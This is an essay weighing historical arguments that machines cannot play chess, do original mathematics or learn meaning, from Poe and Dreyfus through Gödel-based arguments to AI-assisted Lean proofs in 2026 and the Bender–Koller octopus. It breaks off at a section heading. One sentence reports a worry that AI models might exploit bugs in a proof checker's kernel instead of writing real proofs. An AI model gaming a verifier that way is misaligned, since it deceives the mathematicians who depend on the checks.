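Poe was still right that a person operated the Turk, and some of his other evidence was good. He noticed that the figure's shoulder stirred about two seconds before its arm moved. If the opponent took back a move in that interval, the arm stayed still, even though Maelzel had not yet copied the change onto the Turk's own board. Somebody was evidently watching the opponent's board. Willis had noticed that the Turk might make 63 moves on one winding of its key, while at other times Maelzel rewound it after three. According to the New-York Spectator's *Notice of Maelzel's Chess-Player*,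 Poe also pointed out that Maelzel's attendant, Schlumberger, was always missing during the game. These observations support Poe's conclusion about the Turk, and his a priori demonstration adds nothing to them.

### Searching a tree of moves

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wanted a program that would play a "tolerably good" game, which is far easier than a perfect one. His proposal needs two things. One is an evaluation function, a formula that gives each position a score. A shortened version of Shannon's is

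*f* = 9(*Q* − *Q*′) + 5(*R* − *R*′) + 3(*B* − *B*′ + *N* − *N*′) + (*P* − *P*′) + 0.1(*M* − *M*′)

where *Q*, *R*, *B*, *N* and *P* are the numbers of White's queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, *M* is the number of legal moves White has, and the primed letters are the same quantities for Black. Shannon's own version also penalises weak pawns and values the king at 200, more than everything else together, so that nothing can compensate for losing it.

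The other is a search through the game tree, the branching set of possible moves and replies. The program follows the tree to a fixed depth, scores the positions it reaches and works backwards, assuming that each side chooses its best move.

Suppose the two sides are level and White has three moves to consider. The table gives the score, counting only the pieces, after each kind of reply.

| White's move | Black recaptures | Black takes a pawn elsewhere | Black takes nothing | Worst case for White |
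|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes a defended pawn | −8 | 0 | +1 | −8 |
| Knight takes an undefended pawn | not possible | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| White takes nothing | not possible | −1 | 0 | −1 |

A program that looked only at its own move would rate the two captures equally, since each wins a pawn. One that also looks at the opponent's reply finds that the first capture loses the queen. It therefore plays the knight's capture, which has the highest worst-case value in the last column.

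Every step of this is determinate. The tree represents what Poe called the opponent's "indeterminate will" as a set of branches. The program only needs a reply to each branch, so it doesn't have to predict which one the opponent will choose.

The evaluation is crude, and in the middle of an exchange it can be badly wrong. When White's queen takes Black's, White is nine points ahead until Black recaptures. Shannon therefore wanted the program to follow captures through and apply the formula only once the position had settled. But neither a machine nor a person needs a perfect evaluation to play well. The mathematician Norbert Wiener observed in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that game-playing machines work much as expert human players do, using incomplete strategic evaluations.

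### Taube on "playing"

In a letter from around 1961, Mortimer Taube, who had a doctorate in philosophy and was known for his work in library science, declared that machines "cannot play chess any more than they can play football". Bardi (2024), in *Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI*, describes his 1961 book *Computers and Common Sense* as an attack on the inflated expectations surrounding artificial intelligence.

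Taube's claim was about the word "game" in what he considered its usual sense. He did not deny that a machine could choose good moves, though without his reasons the claim looks like one of the worst predictions ever made about computers. He argued that a human player sees that the line between two pieces is empty, and that much of the enjoyment of chess comes from seeing such relationships. A digital machine can only establish by a series of calculations that the line is empty, and Taube held that this is not the same as seeing it.

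So no tournament result could refute him, and his remark doesn't belong on a list of failed predictions. It also gives no information about how well machines will do. As an account of the word "play" it is doubtful too, because requiring the visual experience of an empty line excludes not only computers but also people blind from birth, who do play chess.

### What Dreyfus claimed in 1965

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, forecast that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus cited this forecast near the start of a scathing report on the field. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had hired Dreyfus to evaluate the work of Simon and his colleague Allen Newell, and it released the report over their objections (Brey 2001).

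Chess programs were easy to criticize when Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). In 1956 a program at Los Alamos had played poor but legal chess on a six-by-six board. Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw then wrote one for the full board, and in October 1960 it lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Dreyfus wrote that "still no chess program can play even amateur chess", although one had been predicted to win the championship by 1967.

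Dreyfus argued that chess players choose a move in two steps. They first notice that something interesting is going on in one part of the board, helped by a vague awareness of the rest, and then work through particular moves. He called these steps "zeroing in" and "counting out". In his view, computers could only count out, and the number of possibilities in chess grows too fast for that to work. Rules of thumb for ignoring unpromising moves would either discard some good ones or leave too many to examine.

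Dreyfus called this barrier "only a practical objection" for a finite game such as chess, because a machine could in principle calculate everything. A few pages later he suggested that there might also be a barrier in principle. To evaluate a position properly, a program needs a definition of "danger". Whether a piece is in danger depends on the rest of the position, including whether other pieces are in danger, so an adequate definition would be circular. People avoid this circularity by making the idea only as precise as the decision requires, which Dreyfus thought a digital computer could not do.

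He concluded that computers could have only limited success in games like chess, that they were near their limit, and that significant progress would have to wait for an entirely different sort of machine.

However, he never wrote in the report that no computer would ever beat a master, and he offered no proof. He conceded that anyone who insists on an a priori proof of impossibility is hard to convince, and asked readers to look at "the promises and the results" instead. He also thought that a human player who picked the interesting area and let a machine count out the alternatives would be "a formidable opponent", and such teams did later play very strong chess.

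Other writers have attributed bolder claims to Dreyfus. Gardner's *Can Computers Ever Learn How to Be People?* (1972) described Dreyfus as convinced that no digital computer would ever play grandmaster chess. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* attributes to a 1992 book by Dreyfus the view that formidable chess computers would forever remain science fiction. That would have been an odd view to hold in 1992, since computers had already beaten grandmasters.

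The argument about danger fails because a program doesn't need an adequate definition of danger. It can use a crude count of the pieces and detect danger by searching ahead. In the table above, the formula doesn't account for the risk to White's queen, but the program finds Black's recapture by looking one move ahead. Dreyfus's linking premise, that a machine must evaluate positions roughly as a person does, excluded the method that eventually worked.

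### Mac Hack and Papert's reply

In 1967 Dreyfus played Mac Hack, a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and lost. Seymour Papert, a mathematician there who had arranged the game, described it in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). A computing newsletter printed the moves under Dreyfus's line about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction.

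Dreyfus was right about the wording, but Papert had a good answer. Dreyfus had used the fact as evidence that a boundary was near. If Mac Hack was a significant advance, that inference was wrong. If it was not, then programs could play better than most chess players and still be within the "near" boundary, which made the boundary of little interest.

Papert's main complaint was that Dreyfus took the failure of one algorithm as a sign that no algorithm could succeed. Dreyfus had said that checkers programs succeeded because they could explore every possibility twenty moves ahead, which is impossible in chess. Papert pointed out that it is impossible in checkers too. With about seven legal moves in each position, twenty moves give 7²⁰ sequences, or roughly 80,000 trillion. Chess is harder, with about 30 legal moves in a typical position, but the difference is one of degree. Papert wrote that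 Dreyfus's theory took account of no number "between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". Faster machines and better programs could make up the difference between the two games.

Papert was much less convincing when he defended his colleagues. He wrote that one could more easily accuse Simon of underestimating the field's potential than of exaggerating it. His memo is dated January 1968, two months after Simon's ten-year deadline had passed with no computer close to winning the championship.

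Armstrong and colleagues nonetheless judge Dreyfus prescient. They say he foresaw that the optimism of 1965 would fade, expected computers to struggle with ambiguity and context, and understood how differently people and computers work. They also credit him with predicting that decent chess computers were a long way off, but a computer beat him at chess about two years later. Their judgment is fair for artificial intelligence as a whole, but chess is a poor example of his foresight.

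Simon's forecast did much worse than Dreyfus's scepticism over the decade it covered. Simon was wrong about the timing, but a computer did beat the champion, 40 years after he spoke instead of ten.

### Deep Blue and today's engines

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in New York. Kasparov had never lost an official match, according to the Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines*, and the players were level before the sixth and final game. Deep Blue won that game and the match, 3½ points to 2½. Kasparov's title was not at stake.

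Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second. Shannon had written that a special machine with a "chess organ" would be ideal but too expensive, and IBM in effect built one, with hundreds of chips designed for chess.

Speed alone would not have been enough. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking six moves ahead for each side gives 30¹² final positions, which Deep Blue would have needed about 84 years to examine. Programmers had known since the 1950s how to avoid most of this work. Suppose the program has already found that the knight's capture in the table above guarantees a score of at least 0. Once it finds that the queen's capture can lead to a score of −8, it can drop that move without examining Black's other replies, because those replies can't make the move worth choosing.

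This method, called alpha-beta pruning, always reaches the same decision as the full search to the same depth. At best it reduces the number of final positions to about twice the square root of the original number, which here is about 1.5 billion. Deep Blue could examine that many in about seven seconds. Dreyfus was right that a search would either discard good moves or keep growing exponentially. With alpha-beta pruning the search still grows exponentially, but slowly enough for a fast machine to beat the champion.

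Stockfish, a free chess program that runs on an ordinary laptop, now has a rating about 700 points above the highest any human has reached. The two rating lists aren't strictly comparable, but if they were, the best human player would score less than two points in a hundred games against it. Hsu (2025), in *Computer Chess Programming as told by C.E. Shannon in the year 1950*, notes that programmers still use many of Shannon's ideas. The strongest engines often draw with each other, so they still fail Poe's test, which was that a true machine would always win.

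The evaluation function has changed the most. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which was given only the rules and learned to evaluate positions by playing millions of games against itself. It beat a contemporary version of Stockfish while examining a small fraction as many positions per second, because it had learned which moves were worth examining. This looks much like Dreyfus's zeroing in, and AlphaZero ran on digital computers. Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion with a far less selective search.

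### Chess without general intelligence

Some years before the match, an interviewer asked Kasparov whether a computer would one day be world champion. *Chess and Computers* reprints his answer: "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" Kasparov said that no program would ever surpass human intelligence, including intuition and imagination, and asked whether anyone could see a machine writing a novel.

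This reasoning assumes that beating the world champion takes general intelligence. Many enthusiasts for artificial intelligence shared that assumption but drew the opposite conclusion. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Both sides were wrong, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov but could only play chess. *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* recalls that the match had seemed to threaten humanity's image of itself as uniquely intelligent, but the result had little bearing on that image.

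Shannon wrote in 1950 that, because people generally believed skilful chess required thinking, a good chess program would force them either to admit that machines could think or to restrict their concept of thinking. After Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, many chose to restrict it. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most people came to see the victory as showing that chess could be reduced to a mass of calculations. The Time essay *How Hard Is Chess?* remarked that "in retrospect, it was a piece of cake". The Wilson Quarterly's article reports that the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord considered the ability to create, for example by writing fiction, the true test of computer intelligence.

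People can reasonably change their minds about whether chess requires thought. Before anyone had built a strong chess machine, it was fair to guess that only a generally intelligent being could play at that level, and Deep Blue was good evidence against the guess. But someone who had said that machines would never play master chess because they can't think still made a false prediction, even if they later decided that chess never required thought.

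## Gödel's theorem and machine mathematics

Chess is a finite game, so a machine could in principle play it perfectly. But in 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms and rules can prove every truth about the whole numbers. Some philosophers have since argued that this means there is a permanent gap between minds and machines. They start from a theorem that logicians accept, whereas Poe and Newcomb had only informal reasoning.

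### The sentence without a proof

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them, precise enough that a machine can check whether a supposed proof follows the rules. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel proved in his first incompleteness theorem that for every consistent formal system *F* that can handle the addition and multiplication of whole numbers, there is a true sentence *G* about whole numbers that *F* can't prove.

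Gödel's trick was to give every formula and every proof a number, much as a computer stores text as numbers. Whether a given proof establishes a given formula then becomes a question about numbers, which *F* can settle by calculation. Now take this formula:

*A*(*n*): *F* has no proof of the sentence that results from putting the number *n* into formula number *n*.

*A*(*n*) has its own number, say *a*. Putting *a* into the formula gives *A*(*a*), which means that *F* has no proof of the sentence formed by putting *a* into formula number *a*. That sentence is *A*(*a*) itself, so *A*(*a*), which is *G*, amounts to "*F* has no proof of this sentence".

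Suppose *F* proved *G*. A calculation within *F* could verify that proof, so *F* would also prove that *G* is false, making *F* inconsistent. So if *F* is consistent, it has no proof of *G*. That is what *G* means, so *G* is true.

If *F* is one of the systems mathematicians normally use, it can carry out this reasoning too, and prove "if *F* is consistent, then *G*". If *F* could also prove its own consistency, it could prove *G*, which it can't do if it is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second theorem, and it is a problem for the arguments that follow.

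### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that the first theorem proves that minds are not machines. The argument has four steps:

1. A machine has a definite number of kinds of operation and of built-in assumptions. Anyone with enough paper could write these down as rules and axioms, so whatever the machine can produce as true is a theorem of some formal system *F*.
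2. A machine that models the mind must be able to do arithmetic. If it is also consistent, there is a sentence *G* that it can't produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that *G* is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine can't. The same goes for any machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Lucas anticipated the obvious repair, which is to add *G* to the machine's axioms. This produces a different machine with its own unprovable sentence. A machine could even add such sentences automatically and without end, but some finite rule would have to generate them, so Gödel's construction would still apply to the enlarged system. Lucas described the dispute as a game in which his opponent names a definite machine and Lucas finds a sentence it cannot prove.

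Armstrong and colleagues summarise Lucas as arguing that AI is impossible, but his claim was weaker. He thought people could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and that machines would outdo human minds at some pieces. He denied only that a single machine could simulate every piece. He also allowed that a very complicated construction of valves and relays might turn out to have a mind of its own and answer the Gödel question correctly, but wrote that it would then no longer be a machine in the relevant sense. This makes his conclusion very hard to refute, because any device that passed the test would not count as a counterexample.

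### Whether people can know that they are consistent

The third step is the weak one. Gödel's proof shows that *G* is true *if* *F* is consistent, and *F* can prove this conditional itself. To conclude that *G* is true, which *F* cannot prove, a person has to know that *F* is consistent. Mathematicians have good reasons to believe this of the systems in textbooks. But for a machine as complicated as a mind, someone would have to study the whole program and establish that it could never contradict itself.

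Lucas conceded that there is no absolute proof of consistency, but argued that people can conclude informally that they are consistent. In his view, human contradictions are mistakes, which people withdraw when they notice them. An inconsistent formal system proves every statement, but people don't accept every statement. He added that thought is possible only if we assume our own consistency, and that we can in a sense "decide to be consistent".

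Someone can decide to be consistent and still fail. Gottlob Frege, an exceptionally careful logician, meant to be consistent, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him in a letter that his axioms for arithmetic led to a contradiction. Lucas himself mentions that naive set theory was deeply embedded in common sense and still turned out to be inconsistent.

If informal grounds are enough for people to believe they are consistent, it is hard to see why a machine couldn't use them too. It could check its record, find no uncorrected contradictions, and report that it is probably consistent. Gödel's second theorem only prevents a consistent machine from proving its consistency within its own system.

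### Turing's reply, and machines that make mistakes

Alan Turing had discussed what he called "the mathematical objection" in 1950, eleven years before Lucas's paper. He accepted that every machine of the relevant kind has questions it can't answer correctly, but pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect is free of such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too. He considered catching out one machine a "petty triumph", since another machine might answer the same question correctly and nobody could triumph over all machines at once.

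Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, recalled writing the original paper in the wake of Turing's. In that paper he replied to Turing that the question is whether minds and machines are the same, not whether one is superior, so one difference, however trivial, is enough to show that they are not. The logic is correct, but the difference still has to exist, and Turing's first point was that nobody had shown it does.

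The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made the point in a 1962 reply, also called *Minds, Machines and Godel*, which compared the argument to a "logical conjuring-trick". His example was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it, while everyone else can see that it is true, but nobody would conclude that everyone else has a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

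Turing also told an audience of mathematicians in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and that the theorems put no limit on a machine that makes no claim to be infallible. Lucas disagreed, arguing that a fallible machine that corrects itself is still subject to Gödel's results. The logician Hartley Rogers had suggested a machine that adopts unproved statements provisionally and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas answered that such a machine would still follow definite rules, so Gödel's method would still apply to it.

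According to a footnote in Lucas's paper, Gödel's theorem applies to a machine that adds statements as long as some mechanical procedure can list all the statements it adds. A machine that also withdraws statements may not meet this condition. Listing its final views requires knowing which of its present views it will later give up, and there may be no mechanical way to find out. One can still construct a self-referring sentence for such a machine. But to see that the sentence is true, a person would have to know that everything the machine permanently accepts is true, which is much more than knowing that the machine is consistent.

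Lucas's argument also needs the hidden premise that Armstrong and colleagues identified, which treats a real program as an ideal reasoner. A formal system contains everything that follows from its axioms, so a single contradiction makes every statement provable. A running program, like a person, has time to work out only some of the consequences. Mathematicians used naive set theory for years before Russell found the contradiction in it, without concluding that 1 = 2. A program can also keep working despite a contradiction in its axioms. No theorem prevents it from printing its own *G* as an unproved belief.

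Lucas's first step relies heavily on the premise that what a machine can output is the same as what a formal system can prove. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether this premise is right.

### Penrose's version

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His central conclusion, which is more careful than Lucas's, is that mathematicians do not establish truths by following an algorithm they can know to be sound (one that yields only truths).

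A critic can accept this and still think that the mind is a machine, because mathematicians might be following an algorithm too complicated for anyone to know that it is sound. Penrose answered that people who want to build an intelligent machine intend to use methods they understand, including methods of learning, and that these methods could be written out and studied. But someone can know how a machine learned without knowing whether all its conclusions are true. AI companies, for example, know how they train their models but still have to check the models' proofs.

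*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that doesn't require anyone to inspect a machine. A mathematician supposes that a system *F* captures all her reasoning, which she is sure is sound. If the supposition is right, adding the statement "I am *F*" to *F* gives a sound system, *F*′, whose Gödel sentence is true. She has worked this out from the supposition, so *F*′ should be able to prove that sentence. By Gödel's theorem it can't, and she concludes that she is not *F*.

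The philosopher David Chalmers objected in 1995 that the contradiction comes from her certainty that she is sound. The sentence "My reasoning cannot establish this sentence" illustrates this informally. If she could establish it, it would be false, and she is sure that she establishes only truths, so she concludes that she can't establish it. But that is what the sentence means, so she has now established it. This contradiction arises without assuming anything about machines, and a wholly nonmechanical mind would run into it too. It is therefore sensible to give up her claim to know that she is sound.

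Penrose replied that he needed soundness only for a narrow class of statements, such as that a specified calculation never ends, and only for those that mathematicians regard as unassailable. Mistakes didn't worry him, since mathematicians can recognise and correct them. This is a better position, but it still asks a lot of mathematicians' certainty. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map belongs to that narrow class, since it amounts to saying that a search for a counterexample would never end. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the hole. (The theorem is true, but Kempe hadn't proved it.)

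### What machines had proved by December 2026

Gödel's theorem is about sentences that have no proof in a given system, so it puts no limit on how good a machine can be at finding the proofs that exist. In principle even a simple program can find all of them by checking every string of symbols, in order of length, to see whether it is a proof. That is hopelessly slow, so the open question was whether machines could find hard proofs in a reasonable time.

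Most of the recent evidence comes with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program, the kernel, checks every step, and a person then has to check that the theorem written in Lean is the intended one. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that the company had put the results fully into Lean.

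On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved, and that 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof. The model fits Turing's description of a fallible machine, since within days there were three withdrawals and 14 repairs, which the paper calls normal at the frontier of mathematics.

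Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. Waves can focus very sharply at some moments, and the conjecture is that they are much less concentrated at a typical one. Human mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. According to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), the models produced a proof for every dimension on 18 October, and a Lean version passed the checker the next day. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, on how little room is needed to turn a needle in every direction, which people had proved in three dimensions only in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October, calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that experts would have to turn into understanding.

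A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

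Nobody can referee 17 million lines by reading them. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) described in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a day after the release, how they had established four things:

- experts had vetted the Lean statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics
- dozens of people had compiled the code without errors
- two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement
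- several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof

The last check mattered because the kernel is a program and can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had therefore just built a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

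That guarantee depends on set theory being sound. Some assumption like this was unavoidable, because by Gödel's second theorem a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The mathematicians who accept the proof also rely on this assumption, and they have no proof of it that the machines lack.

On 2 December Google DeepMind published a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Ordinary whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If √−5 counts as a number, for instance, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. The class group of a number system measures how badly unique factorisation fails. In the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how class groups vary across a family of such systems called the imaginary quadratic fields. One of their predictions is that these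 class groups contain, on average, exactly two elements whose fifth power is the identity, counting the identity itself.

Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn proved the matching statement for three in 1971. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that Cogentic, a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, proved the one for five under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. DeepMind checked the main theorems in Lean, using only the standard axioms.

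### Which claims the proofs refute

People who inferred from Gödel's theorem that computers can't do original mathematics were wrong, as were those who thought that solving a major open problem takes a faculty that digital computers lack. The October results are the clearest evidence of this. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that most of them came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge worked with Claude for months. A sceptic can still give some of the credit for the Riemann hypothesis and Cohen–Lenstra results to the mathematicians who guided the machines.

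Armstrong and colleagues drew a weaker prediction from Lucas, that self-reference would be a problem for advanced AI. Mathematics has so far provided no support for this prediction either. Computers had no special difficulty even with Gödel's own theorem, and Natarajan Shankar used one to verify a proof of it in 1986.

The 2026 proofs count more against Penrose than against Lucas. Penrose held that mathematical understanding depends on physical processes in the brain that no computer can even simulate, so a computer's observable performance should eventually fall short of mathematicians'. The proofs don't strictly refute him, because he didn't name a particular problem that a computer couldn't solve. But hard open problems were the natural place to look for the shortfall, and it hasn't appeared there.

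Progress in machine mathematics does not refute Lucas's philosophical claim that no single consistent machine is a complete model of the mind. A machine could prove every theorem that people have ever proved and still have a Gödel sentence it could not prove. But the claim's survival is not evidence for it, since Lucas framed it so that no performance could count against it. The claim still depends on a person being able to know that the machine is consistent. If someone chose Claude as the machine in Lucas's game, Lucas could not make his first move, because Claude sometimes contradicts itself and Gödel's theorem guarantees an unprovable truth only for consistent systems.

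## Machines that learn language and human-like thought

Lucas and Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue about what a finished machine could prove. Other critics have tried to show that no machine could learn language, or human-like behaviour in general, from examples. Several of these critics started from undisputed theorems.

### Three older theorems

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about perceptrons, a simple early type of learning machine. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by adjusting its weights after mistakes.

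A single perceptron can't detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. To do so, a perceptron with weights *a* and *b* and threshold *t* would have to output 1 when either input is on alone, so *a* and *b* would both have to exceed *t*. It would also have to output 0 when both inputs are off, so *t* would have to be at least zero. But then *a* + *b* would also exceed *t*, and the perceptron would wrongly output 1 when both inputs are on.

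Minsky and Papert proved more general results about perceptrons whose inputs are detectors, each covering part of a picture. To tell whether a picture has an odd number of black dots, at least one detector has to cover the whole picture. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, the detectors have to cover more dots as the picture grows.

These theorems still stand, but they cover only machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. With a second layer, one unit can detect that at least one input is on, another can detect that both are, and a final unit can combine their answers. Minsky and Papert knew this, but offered an "intuitive judgment" that extending the theory to layered machines would be sterile, and invited others to confirm or reject it. Researchers rejected it in the 1980s, when they learned to train layered networks by calculating how much each weight had contributed to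 an error. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, separates the proved claim about single layers from a broader reading that layered networks can't handle complex functions at any practical size. Only the broader reading conflicts with today's networks. Papert had accused Dreyfus of inferring from one algorithm's failure that none could succeed, and he and Minsky made a milder version of the same mistake in their judgment about layered machines.

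E. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem is about learning a language from examples alone. The learner hears sentences one at a time and guesses a grammar after each. Every sentence of the language eventually appears, but nobody tells the learner that something is not a sentence. The learner succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on a correct grammar. Gold proved that if a family of languages contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one, no single learner can succeed on every language in the family for every order of the sentences.

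The proof uses an adversary. Suppose the infinite language consists of the sentences *a*, *aa*, *aaa* and so on. The adversary repeats *a* until the learner guesses that it is the only sentence, which the learner must eventually do because that guess might be right. The adversary then adds *aa*, waits for the learner to guess that there are exactly two sentences, and continues in the same way. If the learner ever fails to make the expected guess, it fails on a finite language. Otherwise it keeps changing its guess forever and fails on the infinite one.

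Some linguists inferred from Gold's theorem that children, who get few corrections, must be born knowing a good deal of grammar. Gold more cautiously suggested that human languages might be less varied than people assumed, that children might get corrections nobody had noticed, or that the order in which they hear sentences might help. The theorem doesn't apply to language models because their text doesn't come from an adversary and they only have to predict it well, not identify the exact grammar. In 1969 James Horning showed that a learner can identify a broad class of grammars from examples alone if the sentences arrive at random with fixed probabilities.

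The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s, compare learning and search methods across all possible problems. Suppose a lamp depends in some unknown way on three switches, and a learner has seen whether it lights at seven of the eight settings. Exactly two rules fit what the learner has seen, and they disagree about the eighth setting. Averaged over all possible rules, any guess about that setting is right half the time. Likewise, in larger problems, no learning method beats any other on unseen cases when the results are averaged over all possible rules.

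People have taken this to mean that general-purpose learning is impossible, but that conclusion holds only if every rule is equally likely. In the real world, neighbouring points in a photograph tend to have similar colours, and a verb that took an object yesterday usually takes one today. A learner with a suitable inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference for some patterns over others, can therefore do far better than chance.

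*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) contains a related theorem. For any finite list of tasks, an agent's lowest average score over all possible mixes of them equals its score on its worst task, because a mix can consist of that task alone. An agent that scores 99 per cent on 999 tasks and zero on one more therefore has a lowest average of zero. The paper concludes that nobody can define AGI by a fixed average score across all mixes, so anyone who claims to have built it must specify the mix or limit which mixes count. Specifying this is sensible, but the impossibility doesn't follow, since an agent that reaches the required score on every task also reaches it on every mix.

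### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on text has "a priori no way to learn meaning". According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the debate had begun with a blog post and a long argument on Twitter in 2018.

"Climbing towards NLU" describes two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph over an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

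The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only repeat something B used to say, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what sticks or bears are.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the purposes for which people use those expressions. An intent is about something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent from it. The octopus has observed expressions but no intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn how the two are related.

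Guerzhoy finds two arguments here. One is a prediction that text-only models will make mistakes about the world because they can't learn enough about it from text. The other is that predicting text is the wrong kind of activity to count as learning meaning, however well a model does it.

Bender and Koller tested the prediction on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They asked it five times to continue "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They judged the problem beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. But GPT-3 was already out when they presented the paper in July 2020. OpenAI had trained this much larger model on text alone, and after seeing a few examples, it answered every two-digit addition in the company's test correctly.

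GPT-2 also gave bad advice about the bear. One of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. Today's chatbots give much better advice, but they are weaker evidence against Bender and Koller than GPT-3 is, because their developers also train them on images, human ratings and the results of running code. Bender and Koller accept that a model might learn meaning from such data, so even the models that proved open conjectures in 2026 don't refute their claim, which is about models trained only on text.

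In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues tested what a model can learn from sequences of symbols by training a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without ever showing it a board. They could read the position of the discs from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal in that position. The model had apparently learned more than which moves tend to follow which. A sceptic can fairly object that Othello is a tiny formal world, and that the result may not extend to language about the physical world.

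The linking premise in the octopus argument is that a learner can't work out what its data don't directly contain. This is doubtful because what people write depends on what they want and on how the world is, so their text carries a lot of information about both. Astronomers have used the light from stars to work out what they are made of. Guerzhoy appealed to the history of physics in a 2024 note, *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*.

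Bender and Koller's example from programming shows the difficulty. They imagine a model trained on all the Java code on the website GitHub, but never shown a program running, that is asked to predict a program's output. Colleagues pointed out that such code includes unit tests, which state the result a program should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller replied that the tests provide partial "grounding", a connection to something beyond the text, and that developers would have to equip the model to interpret them.

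A model can learn from unit tests just by predicting text. If a test checks the sum of 3 and 5, the model has to produce an 8 to predict the text correctly. If unit tests count as grounding, so do the worked sums, recipes and travel directions in ordinary writing. The principle that form alone can't teach meaning might then be true, but it would apply to almost no real language model.

Guerzhoy's other reading of the argument is much harder to test. Bender and Koller suggest that we might have to conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding if models trained on separate texts in two languages, with no translations to learn from, came to translate as well as ordinary systems. On this approach good performance never counts as evidence of understanding, so no result could refute the claim, just as none could refute Taube's remark that machines can't play chess. But elsewhere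 in the paper they make a claim that could be refuted, which is that a text-only system would fail a sufficiently sensitive Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

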